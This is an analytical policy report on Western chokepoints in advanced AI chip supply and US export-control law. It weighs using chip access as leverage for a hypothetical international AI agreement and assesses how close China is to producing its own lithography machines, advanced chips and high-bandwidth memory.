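# Western control of advanced chips as temporary leverage for AI agreements

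## Who controls advanced chips, and why AI agreements might depend on it

Advanced AI chips are processors designed to do the vast amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply most of the software, machines and factories behind the best of these chips. Their governments can therefore influence how much compute (processing power for AI) other states get. Since October 2022, the United States has used this position mainly to hold China back.

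Some writers on AI governance propose a different use. Chip-supplying countries would sell to states that join an international agreement on AI and refuse those that don't, using access to chips as leverage over states' decisions. China is working to replace its foreign suppliers, so this leverage may weaken over time whether or not anyone uses it. Much of the dispute is about whether to use it soon, save it for later, or not use it at all.

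### From design software to the data center

Engineers describe in code what a chip's circuit should do, and design software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors that a factory can print. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA together hold over 85% of the market for this software, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). No other vendor has more than 5% of any core category. The programs run in sequence, so a designer who replaces one must redo every later step, and factories require particular programs for the final checks. Most licences run for a fixed term, and a customer who stops renewing loses the software.

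Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales and ownership, finds that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design their own AI chips, as does Huawei in China. Nvidia does not own a chip factory, or fab, and sends its designs to a contract manufacturer.

The fab prints the circuit on a silicon wafer in layers, using light, a process called lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines remain important because they print most of the layers even on those chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes every EUV machine in the world and has about 83% of the overall lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In 2025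 it shipped 48 EUV systems and 131 immersion machines, the most capable type of DUV machine. A fab also needs many other tools. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first by revenue. The next four places go to three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and one Japanese company, Tokyo Electron.

Taiwan's TSMC is the leading company in chip fabrication. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts its share of contract chipmaking revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% a quarter earlier. But Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC's share for the year to be 44% under a broader definition of the industry,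 which includes companies that manufacture their own chips.

All these figures combine old and new kinds of chip, so they are only a rough guide to the advanced ones. For those, it is more useful to look at which companies can make them. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought products of the newest generation, called 2-nanometer, to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. Because Intel is American and Samsung is South Korean, their success gives TSMC's customers more choice without giving China a new supplier.

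A finished processor then goes to packaging, where a manufacturer mounts it beside its memory on a common base. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a method called CoWoS. Zeng reports that the company raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month and that some orders were spilling over to other firms. The memory comes mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

Epoch AI estimates that the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership does not reliably show who uses the chips or where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they rely on. American cloud companies also often build data centers abroad. A developer can use chips without importing them by renting computing power in another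 country's data center, which is known as remote access.

Each stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because the suppliers' governments can cut others off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with the one for nuclear materials. Each sensitive good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. But control of the AI chokepoints is split among several governments, and the two narrowest, ASML's machines and TSMC's fabs, are outside the United States.

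### How American law applies to goods made abroad

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence for certain goods or technology to leave a country or pass from one foreign holder to another. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and handles the licences. The rules are based on a list of goods defined by their technical properties. A chip above a given performance needs a licence for certain destinations, whoever the buyer is.

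The Entity List names companies and institutions that may not receive specified goods without a licence, even if other local buyers can get those goods freely. End-use rules instead depend on how a product will be used. For instance, a supplier who knows that a product will go into a Chinese supercomputer may need a licence for an item that would otherwise require none. In November 2026 the Bureau extended this approach to data centers abroad that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

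These instruments would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from American soil. The foreign direct product rule extends them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under American jurisdiction if it meets two conditions together:

- It is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant with a major component that is itself such a product.
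- It is going to a destination, a user or a use that the rule specifies.

A "major component" is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential machine of American design can therefore bring a Taiwanese fab's output under American law. Coverage alone does not ban a shipment, because licence requirements are separate and have their own exceptions. For advanced AI chips, the second condition at first covered only goods bound for China and Macau. It now applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept that scope.

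A related provision, the *de minimis* rule, gives the United States authority over foreign goods that contain more than a minimum share of American content. In October 2023 Washington cut that minimum to zero for certain Dutch lithography machines. The Dutch government already restricted ASML's more precise immersion models, which align successive layers to within 1.5 nanometers. The American rule also covered machines accurate to within 2.4 nanometers. Van Gerven (2023) reports in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government* that ASML now needed Washington's approval for some sales to China that its own government would have allowed. Eleven months later the Dutch extended their licence requirement to the two models concerned, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*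 (2024).

The result in that case was an allied rule instead of an American one, but the same pressure may not keep working. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in late 2026, would require allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment or face unilateral American restrictions. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government called the bill's effect on ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Bloomberg and Reuters, reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, spoke to parliament about the bill on November 26. He said that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it, and that countermeasures were possible if it passed. Any plan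 that treats "the West" as a single seller of chips has to account for such disagreements between allies.

The controls also differ in how long they bind a buyer. Design software needs periodic renewal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) states that the digital keys that renew a licence fall under the same controls as the software they unlock. A lithography machine keeps working after delivery but needs servicing, which the MATCH Act would restrict. An ordinary AI chip, once delivered, needs much less from its maker. Refusing to sell a state more chips slows the growth of its computing power but does not reduce what it already has.

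### Hubs, members and havens

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a general account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observed that a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic in economic networks, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already have. A state gains coercive power from a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can exercise that authority. It can then watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service in Belgium that banks use to arrange international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

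Chips fit the account fairly well. As in the account, design software is a hub because designers, fabs and toolmakers have all built their work around the same few programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security is the domestic institution, and the foreign direct product rule extends US legal authority to hubs in other countries. Both effects would be useful to an AI agreement. Its members could deny chips to outsiders and, because so few companies make the chips, track where new ones go.

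An AI agreement here means an international agreement that limits or monitors the development of advanced AI. A non-member is a state that has not joined, and a haven state is a non-member where developers could do what the agreement forbids its members. As of December 2026, no binding global agreement limits the development of advanced AI, so this discussion concerns a hypothetical treaty.

The most detailed draft agreement comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt must extend to every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United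 States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but the argument does not depend on the exact intervals, because developers, money and skilled people can move to a country outside the agreement. That country would gain the industry the members gave up, and the danger that prompted the agreement would remain. Countries that foresee this have less reason to join or comply.

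The damage done by a single haven outside an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. If an agreement aims to stop anyone from building a certain kind of system, one successful builder defeats it. An agreement to report accidents or share safety tests would lose only the non-member's contribution. The case for using chips as leverage is therefore much stronger for agreements that prohibit or slow development than for those that only coordinate good practice.

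A haven needs compute as well as permissive laws to be dangerous, and for now a large supply of advanced compute depends on the companies described above. Belfield therefore proposes that only states with certified safeguards be allowed to import the most advanced chips. He acknowledges that his scheme assumes performance will continue to depend on very large amounts of compute. Better algorithms, or methods for spreading a training run over many scattered sites, would make it much less compelling. Scher and colleagues likewise expect a fixed amount of compute to yield more capable models each year. Control of chips could therefore lose its value even if China never built a competitive fab.

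### The argument and the main objection

The case for using the leverage soon has five premises.

1. The control exists. The United States and its allies can deny a state the compute it would need to develop advanced AI, and no other supplier can make up the loss.
2. It is eroding. Through indigenization, the replacement of foreign tools, designs and chips with domestic ones, China will in time supply itself and then others.
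3. It can be exchanged for membership. Enough states want chips badly enough to accept limits on AI development in return.
4. The exchange lasts. States that joined for the chips will remain members once they can buy elsewhere.
5. Waiting is worse. An offer made now would achieve more than one made later.

If all five hold, the chip-supplying states should make the offer now. The evidence for the first is good, although several governments share the control and it applies to new supply. The second depends on how close Chinese substitutes come in quality and volume, which is hard to judge from market shares. SMIC's share of contract chipmaking revenue fell from 6% in mid-2024 to 5% in late 2026, while TSMC's rose from 65% to 75%, according to Counterpoint Research. Those shares don't suggest that control is eroding, but the market grew by 36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a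 company with a steady share also grew by 36%. The figures also combine revenue from all kinds of chip, so they reveal little about advanced ones.

The second and fourth premises are also in tension. The faster the control erodes, the more urgent the exchange looks, but the sooner members can get a good supply of compute without accepting the terms. An agreement held together only by chip supply would then dissolve at about the time its advocates predict the leverage will run out. They need either another reason for members to stay or a treaty that achieves its purpose before then.

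The fifth premise also does not follow from the second. A declining asset can still be worth keeping if a much better chance to use it is coming, and Scher and colleagues grant that the political will for their agreement did not exist when they wrote. They also warn that delay makes hardware more likely to spread and supply bottlenecks more likely to loosen. Whether waiting is better depends on how fast political will grows and how fast control over chips weakens.

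The main objection is that using the leverage speeds up its loss. Farrell and Newman expected states that feared coercion to withdraw from the network or build around it. A state that has lost its chip supply, or sees that it might, has a reason to pay for a substitute it would otherwise have found too expensive or too poor in quality. This applies to third countries and allies as much as to China. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that sweeping American restrictions would give other countries a strong incentive to support Chinese chipmaking if China became their only reliable source of advanced chips. In the worst case, the article adds, Japan and the Netherlands might relax their controls on chipmaking equipment, which would let Chinese manufacturers catch up rapidly.

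The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule contains evidence for both sides. It describes China responding to the restrictions with new research money, new factories and support for domestic toolmakers. It also traces China's pursuit of an "independent and controllable" chip industry back decades, long before the 2022 controls. The drawback of using the leverage is small if China would have made most of this effort anyway, but large if the controls turned a long-standing ambition into an urgent and well-funded program.

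The strength of the objection also depends on how chip controls are used. The Carnegie Endowment's warning is about broad restrictions, under which the buyer gets no chips. A state that accepts an agreement's terms does get chips, so it has less immediate need for a Chinese alternative. But it also learns that its supply depends on other governments' approval, and a cautious state might start financing a substitute as soon as it signs.

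## How close China is to making its own advanced chips

Whether Western leverage shrinks over time depends on what chips Chinese companies can make, how good they are and how many they can produce. Four milestones are worth separating because a different kind of leverage ends at each, though news reports often treat any advance as a step to full independence.

| Milestone | What it means | Leverage that ends |
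|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | A machine or chip works under test conditions | None yet, but China can expect to depend on foreign suppliers for less time |
| Volume production | Factories make the product reliably and in large numbers | Refusing to sell or service the product no longer stops the Chinese factories that use it |
| Self-sufficiency | Domestic products made without foreign parts meet China's own demand | Western chip supply no longer influences China |
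| Surplus for export | Chinese companies can also supply other countries | Western chip supply no longer influences those countries |

China can reach these milestones at different times for different products. For example, it already makes AI chips in volume, but on Dutch machines. The order can also vary, since Beijing could export chips while its own developers are short of them.

Self-sufficiency is the hardest milestone to put a date on because China could stop needing foreign tools and parts years before it stops wanting foreign chips. Once it no longer needs those tools and parts, nobody can threaten to shut down its production. But an offer of foreign chips keeps its value as long as those chips are much better than Chinese ones, or China wants more compute than its own factories can deliver.

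### Lithography

The best lithography machines are ASML's EUV systems, and no Chinese company sells anything comparable. They print with 13.5-nanometer light, which neither lamps nor lasers can produce directly, as ASML's *Our business strategy* explains. The machine instead sends at least 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second through a near-vacuum and fires a laser at each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off the light.

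Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors, each built from more than 100 precisely engineered layers. The German company Zeiss takes months to make one. Even these mirrors absorb some of the light, so only a fraction reaches the wafer.

The power of the light source limits how fast the machine works, because a dimmer light takes longer to expose each wafer. ASML's first prototype source delivered one watt in 2010, enough for customers to experiment with. Manufacturers could start volume production only in 2018, when the source reached 250 watts and a machine could process 125 wafers an hour. Today's machines have 600-watt sources and expose about 220 wafers an hour, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts in 2025 and expects to sell machines with that power by 2030. The source also has to stay clean enough to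 run for long periods. The exploding droplets spatter tin around the chamber, and this contamination was one reason EUV took years longer than planned.

China's main EUV project was secret until Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a prototype that a team of former ASML engineers had finished in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss. Other parts came from older ASML machines and from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, so the prototype doesn't show that China can build such a machine from domestic parts. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people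 close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are for the first chips, and volume production can come much later. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips.

In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that produces just over 15 watts, one-fortieth of the power of ASML's current sources. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that 90% of its components are domestic and that the company expects to bring it to market in three to five years. If a machine using it exposed as many wafers per watt as ASML's did in 2018, it would process seven or eight wafers an hour. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) lists long-term stability as a further hurdle. The light source is also only one component of a lithography machine. The Shenzhen team has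 a complete machine, but it relies on foreign components.

Developers also have reasons to announce early. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said China may want to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Both motives are reasons to treat the company's own timetable as optimistic, though not to doubt that the device is real.

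China is much closer with immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water that sharpens the image, but it is still somewhere between a prototype and volume production. In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began making them, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, so these numbers are small for what the report calls mass production. The Chinese model still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts noted that a fab needs machines that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs, and building a handful does not show that.

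Further progress depends on whether Chinese fabs will use Chinese-made machines, because toolmakers find and fix most faults by running real wafers. SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, built a prototype of a less advanced DUV machine in 2011 but has sold almost none. Fabs that can legally buy from ASML get better yields and faster production by doing so, and China still provided about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

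Forecasts for Chinese immersion DUV machines differ in large part because they cover different milestones. The bank UBS, cited in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), expected China to make immersion machines of any kind in high volume between about 2028 and 2031. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) points to the mid-2030s for Chinese machines to support large-scale production of 7-nanometer chips, the class that includes China's AI chips.

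ASML's history is compatible with both answers. ASML shipped its first immersion lithography machine in 2004, and UBS places China at roughly that stage now. It shipped the first model in what became its main DUV line in 2009 and a machine capable of 7-nanometer production in 2015. If China advanced at the same pace from 2026, it would reach those two stages in about 2031 and 2037.

For EUV, the AI Futures Project applies the same kind of reasoning in two ways:

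- **Time taken by the whole industry.** The first commercial research consortium formed in 1997, and TSMC began 5-nanometer production with EUV in 2020, 23 years later. China made EUV a national goal in 2015, which gives 2038. Counting from 2021, when Huawei and others stepped up their work, gives 2044.
- **Time taken from a similar machine.** The Shenzhen prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's customers took another 12 to 14 years to reach 5-nanometer production. Added to 2025, that gives 2037 to 2039.

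These dates are based on one company's experience, and AI Futures Project presents them as a starting point for adjustment. China could be faster because it knows which approach works, whereas ASML tried xenon before settling on tin. China can also hire ASML's former staff, and lithography is one of the targets of a state fund with about $48 billion to invest. But China's suppliers are much weaker than ASML's were. Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive chemicals that even DUV machines need, and a domestic machine that uses Japanese chemicals is still exposed to export controls.

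Other forecasters mostly agree about EUV. UBS thought a Chinese EUV machine was unlikely within a decade. New Kerala reports that Ahn thought a one-off demonstration was possible but a machine for high-volume manufacturing was unlikely in that time. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis seemed more optimistic in March 2026, predicting fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. But ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so even this prediction is consistent with volume production in the late 2030s.

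### Fabrication

Without EUV, a fab can still print fine features by using multi-patterning. It splits a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and exposes the layer once for each, printing each new set of lines in the gaps between the earlier ones. A layer that needs three exposures takes about three times as long on the lithography machine as a layer that needs one. Each exposure must also line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometers. Every added step is another chance for a fault, so multi-patterning lowers the yield (the share of chips that work).

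SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3, the third generation of its 7-nanometer technology. (Nanometer figures name generations and no longer measure any part of the chip.) TechInsights identified the process by taking apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and TSMC has since moved to a newer generation.

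In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) find that SMIC's N+3 equals the overall density of TSMC's N6, a refinement of the 7-nanometer technology that TSMC introduced in 2018. They also report a narrower comparison that favors SMIC, but call it cherry-picked. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nanometers apart, against 36 in Intel's latest laptop chips.

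Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process before the end of the decade. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by about 20%. TSMC plans two further generations by 2029, so its lead would stay at about two to one.

Yield matters most for AI chips because they are large. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working chips is roughly

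Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI gives an example that assumes 70% of Kirin-sized chips, at 137 square millimeters, work. At the same defect density only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimeters would, which is close to the largest size a fab can print in one piece. The formula gives about 18% at 665 square millimeters and 35% at 400. Huawei made almost exactly that reduction between its 2025 and 2026 AI chips, from two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each to two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

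Estimates of SMIC's yields are vague. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometer lines produce substantially fewer good chips per wafer than TSMC's did at equivalent processes. A SemiAnalysis scenario summarized by 3DTested assumes that fewer than half of Huawei's AI chips work. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected significant yield problems with SMIC's N+3 process, mainly because of its tightly packed wiring. SMIC has also tried to make true 5-nanometer chips, apparently without reaching a viable yield. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei AI chip takes around eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes.

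Estimates of China's capacity to make advanced chips differ by more than a factor of two. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites the newspaper Nikkei's sources, who put output of 7-nanometer and better chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis had estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called those figures conservative. Part of the gap may exist because a fab can finish fewer wafers than it has the capacity to start, but the uncertainty is still large. Even 20,000 wafers a month could yield several million of Huawei's AI processors a year if SMIC used them for nothing else. But SMIC also has to make phone chips, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, wants 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

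China has reached volume production at 7 nanometers but is not self-sufficient there. It prints all its advanced chips on ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Some Chinese fabs can still buy one ASML model capable of 7-nanometer work. The MATCH Act would end those sales, as well as servicing for the leading Chinese chipmakers, so even a mediocre domestic DUV machine would be worth having. China is further along in making other kinds of chipmaking equipment. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its tools from American suppliers before 2022 and is now moving to fabs with mostly Chinese equipment, according to TrendForce.

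### Chip design and annual output

Huawei's best AI chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950. In Epoch AI's comparison, Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, almost seven times the Ascend's 2 quadrillion. In a slightly more precise number format, the Ascend has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, similarly finds that the best Chinese chips are closer to Nvidia's hardware of about five years ago than to its current products.

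The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the better of the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar. Many tasks in running a trained model depend more on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. This makes Huawei's chips a better substitute for running models than for training them.

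Nvidia's software widens the gap further. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei tries to compensate by joining more chips into one system. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Chips at opposite ends of such a large system communicate over shared links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well these systems perform.

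Nvidia also makes more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. On paper, Huawei's chips have roughly a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's. In total computing power, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million. That puts Huawei's output below 4% of Nvidia's, or at 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

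Even this overstates what China can make by itself. AI chips normally use stacked memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes little of it. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output by the memory it uses:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese companies can supply | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

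About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, although the smuggling estimates behind this figure are speculative. Many of Huawei's 2025 chips also contained processors made by TSMC, because Huawei obtained around $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its HBM stock in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's chip output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

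For now, the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than lithography does. South Korea, home to two of the three main HBM suppliers, therefore matters more to Western leverage than the attention on ASML suggests. As China produces more HBM, the performance of each chip should become a tighter limit than memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

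Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two or more layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process using only 5-nanometer-class layers. Its first AI chip with stacked layers is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's. The plan matters for leverage because it partly avoids the lithography chokepoint, and American controls do not cover many of the machines that bond the layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But stacking large, hot AI processors is much harder than stacking phone chips, because every layer has to work and the heat has to escape.

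China also depends on foreign chip design software, but Huawei has released several generations of processors since the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019. The stacked designs will need more capable software, though, and Epoch AI counts design tools among the areas where advances are still needed for Huawei to meet its 2031 target.

### How earlier forecasts compare with events

Many predictions about Chinese chipmaking are hard to score because forecasters don't specify which milestone they mean. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from the public, avoided this problem in 2024. It asked whether a Chinese organization would produce an immersion DUV machine capable of processing 140 wafers an hour before 2026, and whether one would produce an EUV machine capable of 90 an hour before 2030.

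| Forecast or claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2002: a state program contracts SMEE to develop a DUV machine | The effort fell short; a 2011 prototype found no commercial buyers (AI Futures Project) |
| December 2023: an SMEE shareholder announces a 28-nanometer machine | The post soon disappeared, and no commercial SMEE model followed (AI Futures Project) |
| March 2025: Chinese media expect Huawei to begin EUV trial production in 2025 and mass production in 2026 | No primary source confirmed it (Tom's Hardware) |
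| April 2025: ASML's chief executive says China needs "many, many years" to develop EUV | A prototype already existed but had made no chips when its existence became public (Reuters) |
| September 2025: the Financial Times reports a target of 2027 for mass production of a domestic immersion DUV machine | Limited production began in July 2026 (The Straits Times) |

China almost certainly missed RAND's first threshold, because production of immersion machines began half a year after the deadline and the machines still needed testing.

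There are too few cases to establish a firm pattern, but the dates for volume production in Chinese announcements and state plans have usually been too early, while prototypes have appeared sooner than outsiders expected. The April 2025 statement may yet prove right if it referred to commercial machines. The main exception to Chinese over-optimism is the DUV program, where production started ahead of the reported target, although five machines are too few to show whether China will meet that target.

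SMIC began shipping 7-nanometer chips in 2022 and has since made them considerably denser without EUV. Four years later, its chips are still in the 7-nanometer class, while TSMC has moved on to 2 nanometers. Estimates based only on wafers made Huawei's prospects seem better than they were. In 2025 SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make enough silicon for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else. Huawei produced about 800,000 finished chips that year, and memory was in short supply.

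Most of this evidence predates the wide use of AI in engineering, so China could progress faster than ASML's history suggests. AI Futures Project treats this as a large source of uncertainty. AI can help write the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine and replace some physical experiments with simulations, though engineers must still do many experiments. ASML reports that neural networks could cut the time to simulate one component of its light source from 24 hours to seconds. ASML can also use such tools to extend its lead, but that would not preserve all of the West's leverage. A Chinese EUV machine ten years behind ASML's would still free Chinese fabs from much of their multi-patterning and let them make far better chips than they can today.

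## Whether export controls speed up the loss of control

China set out to replace its foreign chip suppliers years before the United States restricted them, so its progress since 2022 does not by itself show that the controls backfired. Their effect on leverage depends on whether China will be able to do without Western suppliers sooner than it would have without the controls. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers compare companies and products that the controls affected with similar ones that they didn't. A more direct test came in 2025 and 2026, when Washington reopened sales of two AI chips and Beijing held its own companies back from buying them.

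### How pressure can push both ways

Export controls stop Chinese fabs from buying better foreign machines. Chinese toolmakers then have customers who cannot buy elsewhere, and get the practice on real wafers that they need to improve their machines. An article in the policy journal American Affairs argues that without American controls China's fabs would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools, and that the October 2022 package did the most to change this. According to The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push*, Beijing has since required companies that want a state permit for a new fab to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, and its long-term aim is for them to buy all of it domestically.

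Controls also give Beijing a stronger reason to pay for substitutes. Suppliers outside China lose sales that would have funded their next generation of products, which could make them easier to catch. William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, makes both points in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. He lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the technologies where strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives, but he gives no figures.

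The ways export controls can slow the loss of control are simpler. A fab without the best tools makes fewer and worse chips, so Chinese AI developers have less compute and Chinese chip designers have less income to reinvest. Chinese toolmakers suffer too, because they need foreign parts. Machines already in Chinese fabs wear out faster if their makers cannot service them. Know-how also becomes scarcer. The October 2022 rules barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and the state-run magazine Beijing Review (2022) counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

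Export controls probably hurt domestic chipmaking sooner than they help it. Losing access to a machine hurts a fab as soon as its stocks of spare parts run down, whereas a domestic toolmaker may need ten years to turn a captive market into a good product. If so, a study that follows companies for three or four years will record most of the damage but only the beginning of the recovery.

### What China was already doing

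CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that Beijing called for self-sufficiency in chips in its science plan of 2006, sixteen years before the Biden administration's October 2022 controls, and that Naura, China's largest maker of chip tools, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. But 2021 is a poor guide to what China would have done without any controls. The United States had restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019 and to SMIC in December 2020, so any Chinese fab could see that it might be restricted next.

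The Big Fund, China's main state investment vehicle for chips, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. If the fund had grown by the same proportion between the second and third rounds as between the first and second, the third would have raised about 300 billion yuan. The extra 44 billion is a crude estimate of how much state money the tighter export controls of 2022 and 2023 added. It could be too low, since the 2019 round itself came after Huawei's listing, or too high, since China had more companies worth investing in by 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reports that Beijing made most of its investments in toolmakers through the second round, so state money also began shifting towards tools before October 2022.

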